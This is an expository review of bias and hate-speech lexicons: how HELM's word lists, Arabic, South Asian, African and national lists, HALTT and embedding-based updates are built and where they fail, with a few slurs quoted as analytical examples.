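Dividing each count by the length of its list would not change HELM's gender score, because both lists have 20 words. (The female list has "femen" where the male list has "males". *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), which reprints the lists, describes this as a probable mistake.) For race, HELM uses 20 Asian, 20 White and 16 Hispanic surnames. If all the surnames were equally common, Hispanic names would make up 29% of the raw count instead of a third, and dividing would correct this.

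Görge and colleagues argue that dividing would misrepresent an existing text. English has more words for Christians than for Buddhists for historical reasons, and they want the score to reflect that. The argument doesn't fit their own lists very well, because Islam has more entries than Christianity. About a dozen of the Islamic words appear in two or three spellings, such as "sheikh", "shaikh" and "shaykh", and several others are common surnames.

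Their counts from Small Heap provide a better argument. The last column shows what each group's share would be after dividing by list length.

| Group | Words on list | Matches | Share of matches | Share after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 83 | 42,281 | 69% | 50% |
| Middle-aged | 19 | 6,977 | 11% | 36% |
| Old | 81 | 12,101 | 20% | 15% |
| Christianity | 53 | 16,725 | 61% | 58% |
| Islam | 75 | 5,416 | 20% | 13% |
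| Judaism | 38 | 4,227 | 15% | 21% |
| Hinduism | 33 | 724 | 3% | 4% |
| Buddhism | 18 | 377 | 1% | 4% |

Dividing by the number of terms in each list would put middle-aged people ahead of old people and Judaism ahead of Islam. It would also cut the age score from 0.355 to 0.188. But it would penalise groups with thorough lists, because a rare word such as "zillennial" adds almost no matches but increases the divisor as much as "children" does.

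Görge and colleagues tested a fairer alternative by cutting each age list to its 19 most frequent words. The score changed by only 0.0083, and the order remained young, old, middle-aged. The difference in list length therefore has little effect on the age result, and dividing by length would create a much larger error than the one it was meant to remove.

Raw counts can still distort the comparison between groups if a list misses more mentions of one group than of another, as with toxic language, so they are not the "unbiased view" that Görge and colleagues call them. The printed religion lists include "christian", "muslim" and "buddhist" but not the plurals, and the paper describes matching whole words without reducing them to lemmas. If the software does nothing more, it misses "Christians", "Muslims" and "Buddhists". The same problem can affect users of *FairLangProc* (2025), a software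 package that calculates the score from whatever word lists they supply.

### Balancing the text and retraining the model

Görge and colleagues also used the lists in a program that replaces words for the over-represented group with words for another group, for example "he" with "she". A simple version makes replacements in each eligible sentence with a probability of 50%. A strict version skips sentences that seem to be about politics or history, has a language model choose most of the replacements, and rejects results that are ungrammatical or implausible. One person then judged 100 sentences for each attribute, and counted leaving a sentence unchanged as correct when that was appropriate.

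| Attribute | Original score | Score after simple swaps | Score after strict swaps | Correct decisions, simple | Correct decisions, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

A term list can work well for counting words but badly for swapping them, because words for the same group aren't interchangeable. The simple version of swapping turned a Lutheran credit union into a "satsangi" one and, in a complaint about spoiling "our children", replaced the phrase with "our midlevels". It nearly balanced the age groups, but most of its decisions were wrong. The strict version made far fewer mistakes, but it changed so few sentences about age and religion that the scores hardly changed. Gender is easier to swap because many sentences contain a pronoun without being about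 gender.

Görge and colleagues then trained three language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the text they had balanced for gender and filtered for strong stereotypes. As a control, they also trained the same models further on unmodified text. Many earlier studies compared a retrained model only with the original. The results below are for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Further training | RedditBias (0 is best) | HONEST (lower is better) | Jobs stereotyped as female | Jobs stereotyped as male |
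|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.75 | 0.147 | 0.211, towards women | 0.290, towards men |
| Unmodified text | −1.16 | 0.124 | 0.100, towards women | 0.304, towards men |
| Simple swaps | −1.41 | 0.117 | 0.349, towards women | 0.138, towards women |
| Strict swaps | −1.55 | 0.121 | 0.245, towards women | 0.026, towards men |

RedditBias compares how well a model predicts sentences about a disadvantaged group with how well it predicts the same sentences about the majority group. On this test and on HONEST, which uses HurtLex to measure hurtful completions, training on unmodified text, the control, produced most or all of the improvement. Without that control, the improvement would have seemed to come from the balanced text. In both smaller models, training on the text with strict swaps gave a worse HONEST score than training on the unmodified text.

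The last two columns give the Demographic Representation score for the model's completions of sentences such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a". The strict swaps balanced the total number of mentions of men and women, but not the mentions within each occupation. They almost eliminated the preference for men in jobs such as engineer but increased the preference for women in jobs such as nurse, probably because the program only replaced male words with female ones.

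Görge and colleagues conclude that training on debiased data does not reliably make a model less biased. They used fewer than 19 million tokens, which may be too few to outweigh what a model has learned from its far larger original training data. Balancing that original data might therefore still reduce bias.

### Fewer keywords and a check of meaning

Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, focus on interpreting matches rather than collecting words. They use 97 keywords for ten attributes, including nationality, religion and disability, and usually have only one keyword per group. Their only keyword for Islam is "Muslim", while Görge and colleagues have 75.

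Each keyword has a short description of the relevant meaning, such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity". A large language model labelled whether the keyword had that meaning in each of 1,000 web sentences. The team then trained a much smaller model on these labels to process large amounts of text with little compute. The smaller model accepts "Asian visitors" but rejects "Asian cuisine", a distinction that the team did not find in existing dictionaries. It also rejects "vegan" when it describes nail polish, "female" when it describes fireflies and "Christian" when it is a photographer's first name.

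The two models agreed moderately well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. People also labelled sentences for a few keywords, and their agreement with each other and with the models ranged from 0.56 to 0.70. The small model is therefore about as consistent as a person, but some uses are hard for both people and models to classify.

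Udagawa and colleagues then classified how each sentence portrays the people it mentions. In a sample from Common Crawl, more than 20% of sentences about white people were negative, a much higher share than for other racial and ethnic groups. Many of these sentences may be accurate news reports, like the one they cite about an assault by three white men. A Demographic Representation score would count all of these sentences as mentions without measuring their tone.

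The researchers then removed negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. The probability of "terrorist" appearing in a sentence about Arab people fell to 46% of its previous value, while "generosity" became slightly more likely. They didn't train a language model on the filtered text, and experiments by Görge and colleagues suggest that the benefit might not fully carry over to one.

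A single keyword per group is often enough to compare how texts portray people. Omitting "Sunni" and "Baptist" affects this comparison only if texts portray Sunnis and Baptists differently from the people they call Muslims and Christians. Omitting such terms is a bigger problem when comparing how often groups appear, because the share of mentions that use the main word may vary from group to group.

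The same check of meaning would help with Görge and colleagues' longer lists, because it could remove sentences where "cardinal" means a bird or "Cohen" is just a person's name. At 1,000 sentences per keyword, the large model would have to make 400,000 judgements for their 400 age and religion entries, and a person would have to check 400 descriptions.

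## Lists built for one region: Arabic, South Asia and four national lists

Görge et al. and Udagawa et al. first chose which groups to cover, then found English words for them. In Qatar, Zaghouani, Ibrahim et al. (2026), in *ArabDiscrim*, started from what Arabic speakers had written. They collected 293,056 public Facebook posts about racism and discrimination, dated from July 2014 to July 2024. From a sample of these posts and a web search, they compiled 100 terms for racism, 100 for discrimination and 20 "axes", which are grounds for unequal treatment such as nationality or disability.

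### Rules for choosing Arabic terms

Two native speakers independently read 58,612 posts, a fifth of the collection. They marked words and phrases that refer directly to racism or discrimination, and noted the axis of discrimination if the post mentioned one. The web search for dialect terms covered news sites, dictionaries and regional forums and produced 480 candidates. Each candidate needed three independent sources and the agreement of native speakers, and 87 (18%) passed.

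| Rule | What it keeps out | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sample posts from every year and type of page | A list that mostly reflects one busy year or the news media | Rare terms that happen to fall outside the sample |
| Keep terms that recur across years and types of page | Words tied to one event or one page | New slurs, and slurs that only one community uses |
| Require both readers to agree | One reader's misunderstanding | Words that only one of them knows |
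| Require three sources for a dialect term | Typing errors, private jokes and inventions | Words that people say but rarely write |
| Match only set patterns of each word | Lookalikes such as *unsur* (element), which resembles *unsuriyya* (racism) | Spellings that fit no pattern |

The three-source rule probably affects the least documented dialects most. A word from one Moroccan city may appear on a single forum, while an Egyptian word appears on dozens of sites. The Facebook posts don't make up for this, because Egypt accounts for 41% of the pages and Saudi Arabia for 22%. Zaghouani and colleagues accept that they may have missed new slurs and very local expressions. The two readers also saw only posts found by searching for broad seed terms, so they never saw hostile posts without any of those terms.

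The 200 terms represent fewer than 200 different words because Arabic attaches "and" and "the" to the word that follows, and the published counts include "racism", "the racism" and "and racism" as three terms. Thirteen forms from the same root account for 47% of all matches on the racism list.

### What the Arabic terms match

The most frequent entries on the racism list are "racist" and "racism". Others include "sectarianism", "incitement" and "marginalization". On the discrimination list, one form of the word "discrimination" accounts for 71% of the matches, and "equality" comes second. These words refer to the problem itself rather than demeaning a group, naming one or expressing a stereotype, so a report on racism in football and a campaign for equal pay would both match. The usual Arabic word for discrimination, *tamyiz*, also means "distinction" and is part of the name of Kuwait's highest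 court.

Zaghouani and colleagues say that their collection mixes discriminatory posts with news reports and anti-racist advocacy. They have not measured the list's precision or recall. The list is useful for finding discussions of racism, but a high count for a country could reflect widespread prejudice or frequent protest against it.

They also searched for the phrase "on the basis of" followed by an axis such as nationality, which they consider a high-precision sign of discriminatory framing. Their example is a post saying certain people should not be hired "based on nationality" because they don't integrate. But anti-discrimination laws use the same phrase, so a person would still have to read each match.

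### A South Asian lexicon that matches English

In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a lexicon for scoring text written by a language model. Purdah is the practice of restricting women's visibility and social roles, partly through concealing clothing. The researchers combined two religions (Hindu and Muslim), two genders, four marital statuses and three numbers of children into 48 identities, such as a widowed Muslim woman with one child. For each identity, they asked the model for a daily to-do list, a description of hobbies and values, and a story. They repeated each request 70 times in each of ten languages, which produced 100,800 responses.

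The researchers took 301 terms from published research on subjects such as marriage, infertility and housework in South Asia, and added 41 by hand. Software then added synonyms from WordNet, a general English resource, which brought the total to 923 and supplied nearly two-thirds of the list. For "orthodox", a word that earlier research associated with Muslims, the software returned words about other religions such as Judaism, so the researchers replaced it with "traditional". The list includes favourable words because praising a woman only as a wife and mother can also be a stereotype.

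The model wrote in Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Punjabi, Marathi, Gujarati, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Tamil. The program IndicTrans2 translated each answer into English, and the translations were matched against a lexicon with only English terms. This avoids comparing a long list in one language with a short list in another, but the results depend on the wording of the translations. A Hindi insult for a widow counts only if it is translated as an English word on the list, and a neutral phrase for a woman who runs a home might be translated as "housewife". Rinki and colleagues checked 10 to 20 translations per language, enough to notice gross failures but not to show that the translations are equally good in all ten.

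### How Bias TF-IDF works

The score adapts TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard measure of how characteristic a word is of one document. Here a document is all the text for one identity and one task, such as every story about single Hindu men with no children. There are 48 × 3 = 144 of them. For each listed term:

term frequency = occurrences of the term / all words in the document

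weight = log [(number of documents + 1) / (number of documents containing the term + 1)] + 1

Bias TF-IDF = term frequency × weight

A document's bias score is the sum of the scores of the listed terms in it. Suppose a document of 1,000 words contains "home" and "housewife" 20 times each. If "home" occurs in all 144 documents, its weight is log(145/145) + 1 = 1 and it adds 0.020 to the score. If "housewife" occurs in 47, its weight is log(145/48) + 1 = 2.11 (using natural logarithms) and it adds 0.042. Together the two words give a score of 0.062.

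The weight is never below 1, so a listed word that occurs in every document still raises every score. The formula also treats "happy" and "lonely" alike, and Rinki and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect when context changes a word's meaning.

### Housewives, husbands and missing terms

To-do lists had the highest scores. The table gives the averages for the six Indo-Aryan languages, a family that includes Hindi and Bengali.

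| Identity | Score | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.307 | Men | 0.043 |
| Hindu | 0.202 | Muslim | 0.153 |
| Married | 0.206 | Single | 0.173 |
| No children | 0.181 | Many children | 0.179 |

The gap between women and men was by far the largest. The characteristic words for women included "housewife", "clean" and "chore", while men were only weakly associated with "responsibility". In stories, the model associated married Hindu men with "love" and "happy", divorced men with "fight" and single Muslim mothers with "isolate".

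Part of the sevenfold difference in scores may come from the lexicon. It has 230 to 350 terms for each female identity and 130 to 230 for each male identity, an imbalance that Rinki and colleagues attribute to gaps in existing research. The women's lists are less than twice as long as the men's on average, so length is unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores. But a few very common words on the women's lists could have a large effect.

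The lexicon also misses some stereotypes about men because the published studies hadn't described them. For example, it covers stereotypes about childless women but not childless men, yet in one Telugu answer the model wrote that a childless Muslim man would be expected to have few interests.

The higher score for Hindus contradicts earlier English-language studies, which found more bias against Muslims. Rinki and colleagues point to the association of Hindu women with housework and say the lexicon's coverage may also have contributed. A list centred on marriage and family life is a poor test for other prejudices, such as linking Muslims with terrorism, so the result doesn't show that the model treats Muslims better.

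To-do lists in the four Dravidian languages, spoken mainly in southern India, scored 0.125 on average, compared with 0.177 in the Indo-Aryan languages. Detailed instructions to remove bias reduced the Dravidian figure to 0.100 but barely changed the Indo-Aryan one, which was 0.174. Rinki and colleagues connect this to purdah, which is more common in the north. Differences in how well the model writes each language, or how well IndicTrans2 translates it, could produce a similar pattern. All the text came from mT0-xxl, a 2022 model, because three alternatives wrote unusable text or were too slow. Current models may do much better or have different stereotypes.

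### Four countries, three kinds of word

HateLexicon, the list in *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*, contains words people in each country use. The annotators supplied slurs, names of groups that hate speech targets, and neutral words that are common in hateful posts. They could look for terms in any way they chose.

| Label | Brazil | Germany | India | Kenya |
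|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur | 11 | 18 | 35 | 43 |
| Group name | 4 | 3 | 7 | 29 |
| Neutral word | 30 | 4 | 3 | 21 |
| More than one label | 0 | 24 | 1 | 20 |
| Published total | 45 | 50 | 50 | 116 |

(The labels add up to slightly less than the published totals for Germany, India and Kenya.)

Kenya's list is the longest, although Kenya had only two annotators and the other countries had three or four. The lists differ even more in their mix of labels than in length. Two-thirds of the Brazilian entries are neutral words such as *hora* (hour), while most of the Indian entries are slurs. A match on the Indian list is therefore much stronger evidence of hate than a match on the Brazilian one, so it makes no sense to compare raw match counts.

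Nearly half of the German terms have more than one label. *Schwule* is both an insult and a name that gay men use for themselves. *Goldstücke* means "pieces of gold", but some Germans use it sarcastically for refugees. The Indian list includes the English word "peaceful" as a slur for Muslims. Görge and colleagues had excluded the same word from their Buddhist list as a flattering stereotype. An annotator who knows Indian social media would recognise the sarcasm, but a translator working from an English list of insults would have no reason to include the word.

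The researchers used the list to choose training examples for a classifier. With 64 or 96 examples, giving priority to those containing a slur or group name produced F1 scores 0.02 to 0.06 higher than choosing at random. With only 32 German examples, this method made the results worse. They tested it only on German and Hindi, so the much longer Kenyan list remains untested for this use.

### Lists from the people under attack

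Uli is a browser extension that blurs abusive words on the user's screen. Tattle, an Indian organisation of technologists, researchers and artists, developed it for women and LGBTQIA+ people. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews and discussions with more than thirty activists and researchers, some of whom also supplied slurs. By April 2024 the list had more than 600 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere* (2024). Researchers, activists and feminist organisations had added notes on meaning, usage and severity.

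The activists were not worried about false alarms, because Uli hides posts only from people who chose to use the filter. Tamil slurs can change from one city to the next, so no central list can fully cover them. Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) notes that users can add their own words and that anyone can adapt the open list.

A slur list was much less useful for finding examples of abuse. Arora and colleagues collected about 1.3 million tweets by searching for slurs, following known abusers and gathering replies to prominent women, and most of the tweets were not gendered abuse. The annotators also counted any hate speech aimed at a woman as gendered abuse, even if its words had nothing to do with gender. Word matching can't detect this, because the same sentence may be addressed to a man.

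For *AfriHate*, native speakers supplied keywords in African languages, and social media influencers asked their followers to send in more through an anonymous form. The researchers also took terms from Hatebase and PeaceTech Lab, which publishes lists of inflammatory words, and native speakers reviewed the results. The Kinyarwanda list has 626 keywords and the Swahili list has 36, although far more people speak Swahili. One likely reason is that the Swahili team could also reuse posts from three existing datasets.

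Even keywords supplied by native speakers can produce false matches in a search that covers a whole country. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. In a trial, most of the tweets found with the Hausa keywords were neither hateful nor abusive, so annotators had to pick out likely examples by hand before the main labelling began.

Two lists for Ethiopia show how much length depends on purpose. PeaceTech Lab's list explains roughly 21 inflammatory terms and names another 16 as offensive. Ibrahim, Mulford and colleagues (2024), in *Resources for Annotating Hate Speech in Social Media Platforms Used in Ethiopia*, compiled 2,058 keywords in Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrigna and English. They drew on existing lists, interviews with women in public life and a discussion with 21 people from civil society, UN agencies and women's rights groups. Local partners who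 saw a draft asked why it included words that were not hateful by themselves. The researchers replied that they wanted to retrieve as many hateful posts as possible and that people would then check the results.

### When race is the wrong category

These lists differ from American ones in their categories as well as their words. HELM's surname lists sort people as Asian, Hispanic or White. *AfriHate* has no label for race, but its annotators could mark a hateful post as targeting ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or something else. They chose ethnicity for an isiZulu post that warns dark-skinned people who watch foreigners' films to keep away from eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban. An American list would put Black South Africans and Black migrants in one group, although the post is about the division between them.

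HateLexicon includes names and slurs for the Kalenjin and the Luo, two of the relevant groups in Kenya. In India, caste divides people whom an American list would group together as Asian, or a list of religions as Hindu. The surnames Chaturvedi, Trivedi and Dwivedi, which remained on Görge and colleagues' Hindu list, traditionally belong to Brahmins, who are at the top of the caste order, so a count based on them would favour one part of Hindu society. Rinki and colleagues left caste out because earlier studies had concentrated on it, so their lexicon would also miss caste prejudice unless it involved marriage or family roles.

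Online platforms have also overlooked caste. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Online Caste Hate Speech* found that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube named caste as a protected characteristic only many years after entering the Indian market. Many forms for reporting abuse listed race and gender but still omitted caste.

In the Arabic posts, the most frequent axes were language (16% of mentions), region (11%) and nationality (11%), while skin colour accounted for 8%. The published table splits age into two entries, which together would rank second. The counts measure which words people used in these posts, not how often each group suffered discrimination, but they suggest that a list limited to skin colour would miss most of the discussion. "Sectarianism" is also among the most frequent terms on the racism list. Religious hostility can occur between Sunni and Shia Muslims, and a list with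 the single identity term "Muslim" does not distinguish them.

Politics can be a more common target than any of these. In *AfriHate*, it accounts for about 77% of the targets in hateful Tigrinya posts and 89% in Kinyarwanda, while ethnicity accounts for 68% in Swahili. The choice of keywords affects these shares. The categories also overlap. For example, one Twi post describes Ewe people in one of Ghana's main parties as animals. The annotators labelled it political, but a lexicon limited to gender, race and religion might classify it as ethnic or miss it.

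The papers behind many bias tests outside English don't explain such decisions. In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) reviewed 106 papers with 124 bias tests, some based on word lists and others on sentences. For 52% of the tests, the papers mentioned local annotators or experts but didn't record what cultural problems they dealt with. Another 11% showed no attention to culture. The remaining 36% had documented choices. For example, researchers in Sweden and South Korea merged race with ethnicity and nationality, while others added caste in India, household registration in China, and marital status in South Korea.

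In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) used Google Translate to put 1,042 American test sentences into Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Thai, keeping the original categories, including "race-color". They acknowledge that the sentences reflect American society, but suggest that the importance of Islam in Indonesia and Buddhism in Thailand may explain why models showed more religious bias in those languages. Not every model fits this pattern. With Llama 3, Indonesian had the lowest religious bias score of the five languages tested, including English.

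## HALTT and the tracking of words that turn derogatory

Every list in the earlier sections records usage up to a certain date, so it can become less accurate as people invent new insults and abandon old ones. Sometimes nobody is left to revise the list, as when Hatebase closed in 2022.

### Four ways a list ages

| What changes | Mild example | Effect on an old list |
|---|---|---|
| People coin a new word | "looksmaxxing" | The list misses it |
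| An ordinary word gains a derogatory sense | "karen" | The list misses the insult, or flags women called Karen |
| Writers respell a listed word to avoid filters | "sn0wflake" | The list misses it unless software restores the spelling |
| A group reclaims a slur, or its accepted name changes | "queer"; "Eskimo", now often "Inuit" | The list flags friendly uses, or counts an outdated name as neutral |

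"Looksmaxxing" means trying to become better-looking. It isn't an insult, but it comes from misogynistic "incel" forums, for men who resent women over their own lack of romantic success. Extremists have since used the ending "-maxxing" to coin much nastier words.

A term list can become outdated faster when it is used to moderate posts. Digital Hate Review, a journal that launched in September 2026, summarises research by Patrick Wu and colleagues, who note that people tend to replace a term once moderation software starts flagging it.

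### From 21,263 candidates to 19 words

HALTT, which Franzese and colleagues released in November 2026, covers everyday English words that have become insults while keeping their harmless meanings. They started with nine existing lexicons, including HurtLex, Hatebase and Wiktionary's derogatory terms. Together, these had 30,062 entries, or 21,263 after merging duplicates.

| Filter | Words left |
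|---|---|
| Merge the nine lexicons | 21,263 |
| Keep singular dictionary forms of at least four letters that have a detailed Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Require a neutral sense, a derogatory sense and enough uses in old and new text | 2,503 |
| Have a language model judge the definitions with the word hidden | 522 |
| Have two models answer as linguists of two eras | 23 |
| Have people review the result | 19 |

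The frequency filter used an old collection of about 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964 and a new one of some 52 million online posts from 2001 to 2024, nearly all from extremist forums. A word had to appear at least four times in each collection and no more than 100,000 times in total. The researchers also dropped words with over 30 definitions. Recent coinages could not pass because a word had to appear in the old newspapers, so HALTT deals with only one of the four kinds of ageing.

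The next filter addresses a weakness of language models, which learn mostly from recent text and tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. Franzese and colleagues therefore gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, each word's definitions without the word itself. For "snowflake", the input would describe an ice crystal, a white-flowered plant and a person who takes offence too easily. The model then had to classify whether the word had at least one offensive and one inoffensive meaning.

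The last automated filter checks for change over time. The researchers had two larger models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, list the hateful words among the 522, once as a linguist from the early 20th century and once as a present-day specialist in online abuse. A word counted as shifted if a model listed it in only one of these roles. Over ten runs each, Pro found 48 shifted words and Flash found 36, and the researchers kept the 23 that both had found.

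They then read the definitions of these words and up to ten examples from each collection, and removed "simp", "yahoo", "troll" and "stan". The remaining 19 words include "karen", "snowflake", "swine", "pansy", "tart" and "ratchet" (a toothed wheel, and an insult for a woman). The lexicon lists 117 senses for these words, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory.

### How much depends on the filters

The filter with the hidden word looks too strict and may have discarded many real shifts. Every word that reached it already had both a neutral sense and one that Wiktionary labels derogatory or offensive, so the model should nearly always have answered yes, but it answered no for 79% of the words. When the researchers added quotations and two worked examples, it answered yes for 2,427 of the 2,503. They rejected that version because it removed too few words.

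The models' lists of shifted words were also unstable. Two runs of the same model overlapped by about 20% on average, and runs of different models by only about 5%. Pooling ten runs increased the overlap, with the two pooled lists sharing 23 of 61 distinct words (38%). But further runs can only add words to the pooled lists, so the count of 23 depends partly on the decision to stop at ten.

Franzese and colleagues checked the filters with five control words, "karen", "snowflake", "ratchet", "shill" and "thuggish", and all five survived. This is weak evidence that the filters find most shifts, because the researchers had picked these words as clear examples, and the five make up over a quarter of the final list. The check was even easier for "snowflake", because the instructions to the early linguist list it as not offensive. The same instructions call "Eskimo" offensive, although it was the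 standard English name at the time, which makes it harder for the model to detect that the word's status has changed.

All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their collections, in which the newspapers seldom printed slurs and the modern posts come mainly from extremists. A slur that newspapers avoided would fail the frequency filter even if the people it targets later reclaimed it. Wiktionary may also contribute, since Liartis and colleagues found that it doesn't always record reclaimed uses.

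The word counts may also mislead. Several of the insults are British, such as "nutter" (a mad person), but the old newspapers are American. HALTT gives the neutral sense of "nutter" as someone who gathers nuts, but most of the word's 5,734 appearances in the newspapers are probably surnames. "Swine" has only 237 matches in the 52 million modern posts, which seems very low, so the counts may cover only part of the collection. The paper defines "knacker" (a buyer of worn-out horses) but counts "knocker", so it's unclear which word passed the frequency filter.

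HALTT covers only English and doesn't show when each word became derogatory. Its collections leave out 1965 to 2000, and the researchers didn't use the dates of Wiktionary's quotations because too few were dated. The lexicon is more useful for testing moderation software than for detecting abuse. For example, someone could run a filter on recipes to see how often it flags "curry".

### From forums to everyday feeds

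The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, has tracked newer antisemitic slang over months instead of centuries. For ISD's study *Lexical laundering*, Benzoni (2026) used about 1,000 keywords to collect posts from more than 15 platforms between September 2025 and March 2026. Only 30% to 50% of keyword matches were relevant, so a language model classified every post, with an F1 score of 0.87 against posts labelled by hand. That left about 305,000 antisemitic posts.

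Benzoni describes four expressions that have spread to different degrees from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and other forums.

| Expression | How far it has spread |
|---|---|
| A homophobic suffix added to words for Jews | Nearly three-quarters of uses are still on 4chan |
| An invented number that mocks the six million Jews killed in the Holocaust | Steady use on forums for years, then a sharp rise on X from October 2023 |
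| "Goyslop" | Almost entirely on forums through 2023, then a surge on X and other platforms from late 2025 |
| The ending "-maxxing" | Few Google searches before 2023, then a peak in early 2026 |

Benzoni argues that the suffix has not spread because nobody could mistake it for harmless slang. "Goyslop" is easier to pass off as harmless. It combines *goy*, the Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, with "slop", and comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites spread unhealthy food to weaken everyone else. Some people still use it in that sense, but others mean junk food, or even bad television. One health and wellness creator used it in 37 videos in six months.

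A moderator would probably want "goyslop" on a list, but as the word has spread, each match has become weaker evidence that the writer is referring to the conspiracy theory. When the word was confined to extremist forums, most uses probably did refer to it. The word now appears in nutrition videos, so many matches will come from people who have never heard of the theory, although it still carries the old meaning for those who know it.

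The data are better evidence of when a word spread than of where it spread from. Use of the invented number hardly changed on 4chan but rose sharply on X, and Benzoni links the rise to the war in Gaza. The evidence for "-maxxing" is search interest, which doesn't show who used it or what they meant. The keywords came from ISD's earlier research, so the study could miss a coinage ISD had never seen.

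About a quarter of the posts came from 4chan. Benzoni puts the true share closer to 60%, because ISD kept only a fifth of the posts it collected there. Multiplying 4chan's posts by five gives about that figure, but ISD reduced the posts from several other large sources in the same way, and restoring those too would lower the estimate.

Benzoni concludes that lists of blocked terms can't be updated fast enough and recommends watching for forum words that suddenly become popular elsewhere. He adds that systems that compare meanings will also fail, because "goyslop" looks like ordinary talk about food, but he doesn't test any such systems. A model given an up-to-date description of the term might well do better.

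### Updating a list automatically

Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, tried to find new terms with word embeddings. They merged six English lexicons and removed duplicates and words that are usually harmless, which left 749 words. Hatebase, for instance, lists "India" as a slur, and keeping it would have led the software to suggest the names of other countries.

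The software then compared every word in a collection of posts with the listed words and flagged any with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. People rejected 36% of the flagged words as irrelevant or not toxic. The researchers tried three kinds of embedding and used each resulting list to train a classifier on about 86,000 tweets. These are the results for one type of classifier, a random forest.

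| List | Entries | Accuracy | Precision for hate speech | Recall for hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 749 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Extended with Word2Vec | 1,006 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Extended with GloVe | 1,010 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Extended with BERT | 1,433 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The longest list gave the best result, but this is not clear evidence that the original had gone out of date. Ali and colleagues conclude that language had changed because the classifiers Davidson and colleagues built in 2017 were 90% accurate on their own data and 76% accurate on these tweets. But the tweets date from 2016 and 2017, which left little time for language to change. The labels also differ, since Ali and colleagues had merged "hateful" and "abusive" into one category, while Davidson and colleagues kept hate speech separate from other offensive language.

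The update mattered less when they combined the lists with stronger classifiers. Averaged over six test sets, BERT-HateXplain, one of the two best models, had an accuracy of 0.82 without a list and 0.89 with either the original or the extended list. Detoxify, the other, had an accuracy of 0.84 without a list, 0.87 with the original list and 0.89 with the extended one.

Ali and colleagues also tried their system on 76,378 tweets from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 663 and a commercial service flagged 678; 598 tweets were flagged by both. Most of the 65 that only their system flagged contained newer words, including "karen" and "sigma". One example is "typical sigma behavior", which may be mockery but is hardly hate speech.

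Embedding similarity is better suited to respellings and new insults than to the words in HALTT. A respelled slur has much the same neighbours as the original, but "snowflake" still has many neighbours from weather reports, and an embedding that gives each word a single list of numbers blends that sense with the insult. The method only adds words, and Ali and colleagues leave removing old ones and covering languages other than English to future work.

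People still have to check the suggestions, and some newer tools are designed for this. Wu and colleagues propose one that shows researchers and moderators unfamiliar vocabulary to evaluate.

### Recognising reclaimed slurs

Keeping a reclaimed slur on the list flags friendly uses, but removing it would let insults through. Software would have to tell the two apart from context, which 19 teams tried to do for words about LGBTQ+ people in a 2026 competition. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the data, 4,983 social media posts from 2020 to 2022. Five native speakers read each post and decided whether it used such a word in a reclaimed way.

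| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed uses | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
| Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best F1, averaged over both labels | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Agreement among the English annotators was close to 0, so a low score in English partly reflects uncertain labels. A program that never recognised reclamation would score about 0.48 in English, so the best result, 0.64, is a modest improvement. Most teams trained small models instead of using large language models, although the winning English entry used Claude Haiku 4.5. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

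Software did best in Italian partly because some words were enough by themselves to show whether a slur was being reclaimed. The Italian test posts included a variant of a common slur with two letters swapped, and all 61 uses of it were reclaimed, compared with only 55 of 163 uses of the usual spelling. A program that corrects spellings before matching, to catch people evading filters, would change the variant back into the slur and lose this clue.

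A use that the annotators labelled "no", meaning not reclaimed, wasn't necessarily an insult. They considered only 5 of 247 uses of "queer" in the Spanish test posts to be reclaimed, and 5 of 456 uses of "trans" in the Italian ones. Both are now common identity terms, so many of the remaining uses were probably neutral. Software trained on these labels learns to recognise reclaimed uses, and a moderator who treated all other uses as hateful would remove a lot of ordinary conversation.

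The choice of posts may also have made the task easier. Ferrando and colleagues took search terms from HurtLex, added others after talking to LGBTQ+ people, and then looked for posts that also contained words such as "pride" and "rainbow". They warn that models may rely on these words instead of recognising reclamation.

For Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the short biography on each user's profile, though many biographies contained only phrases like "Music lover". More than half of the entries submitted both with and without biographies did worse with them, and none gained more than about 0.03.

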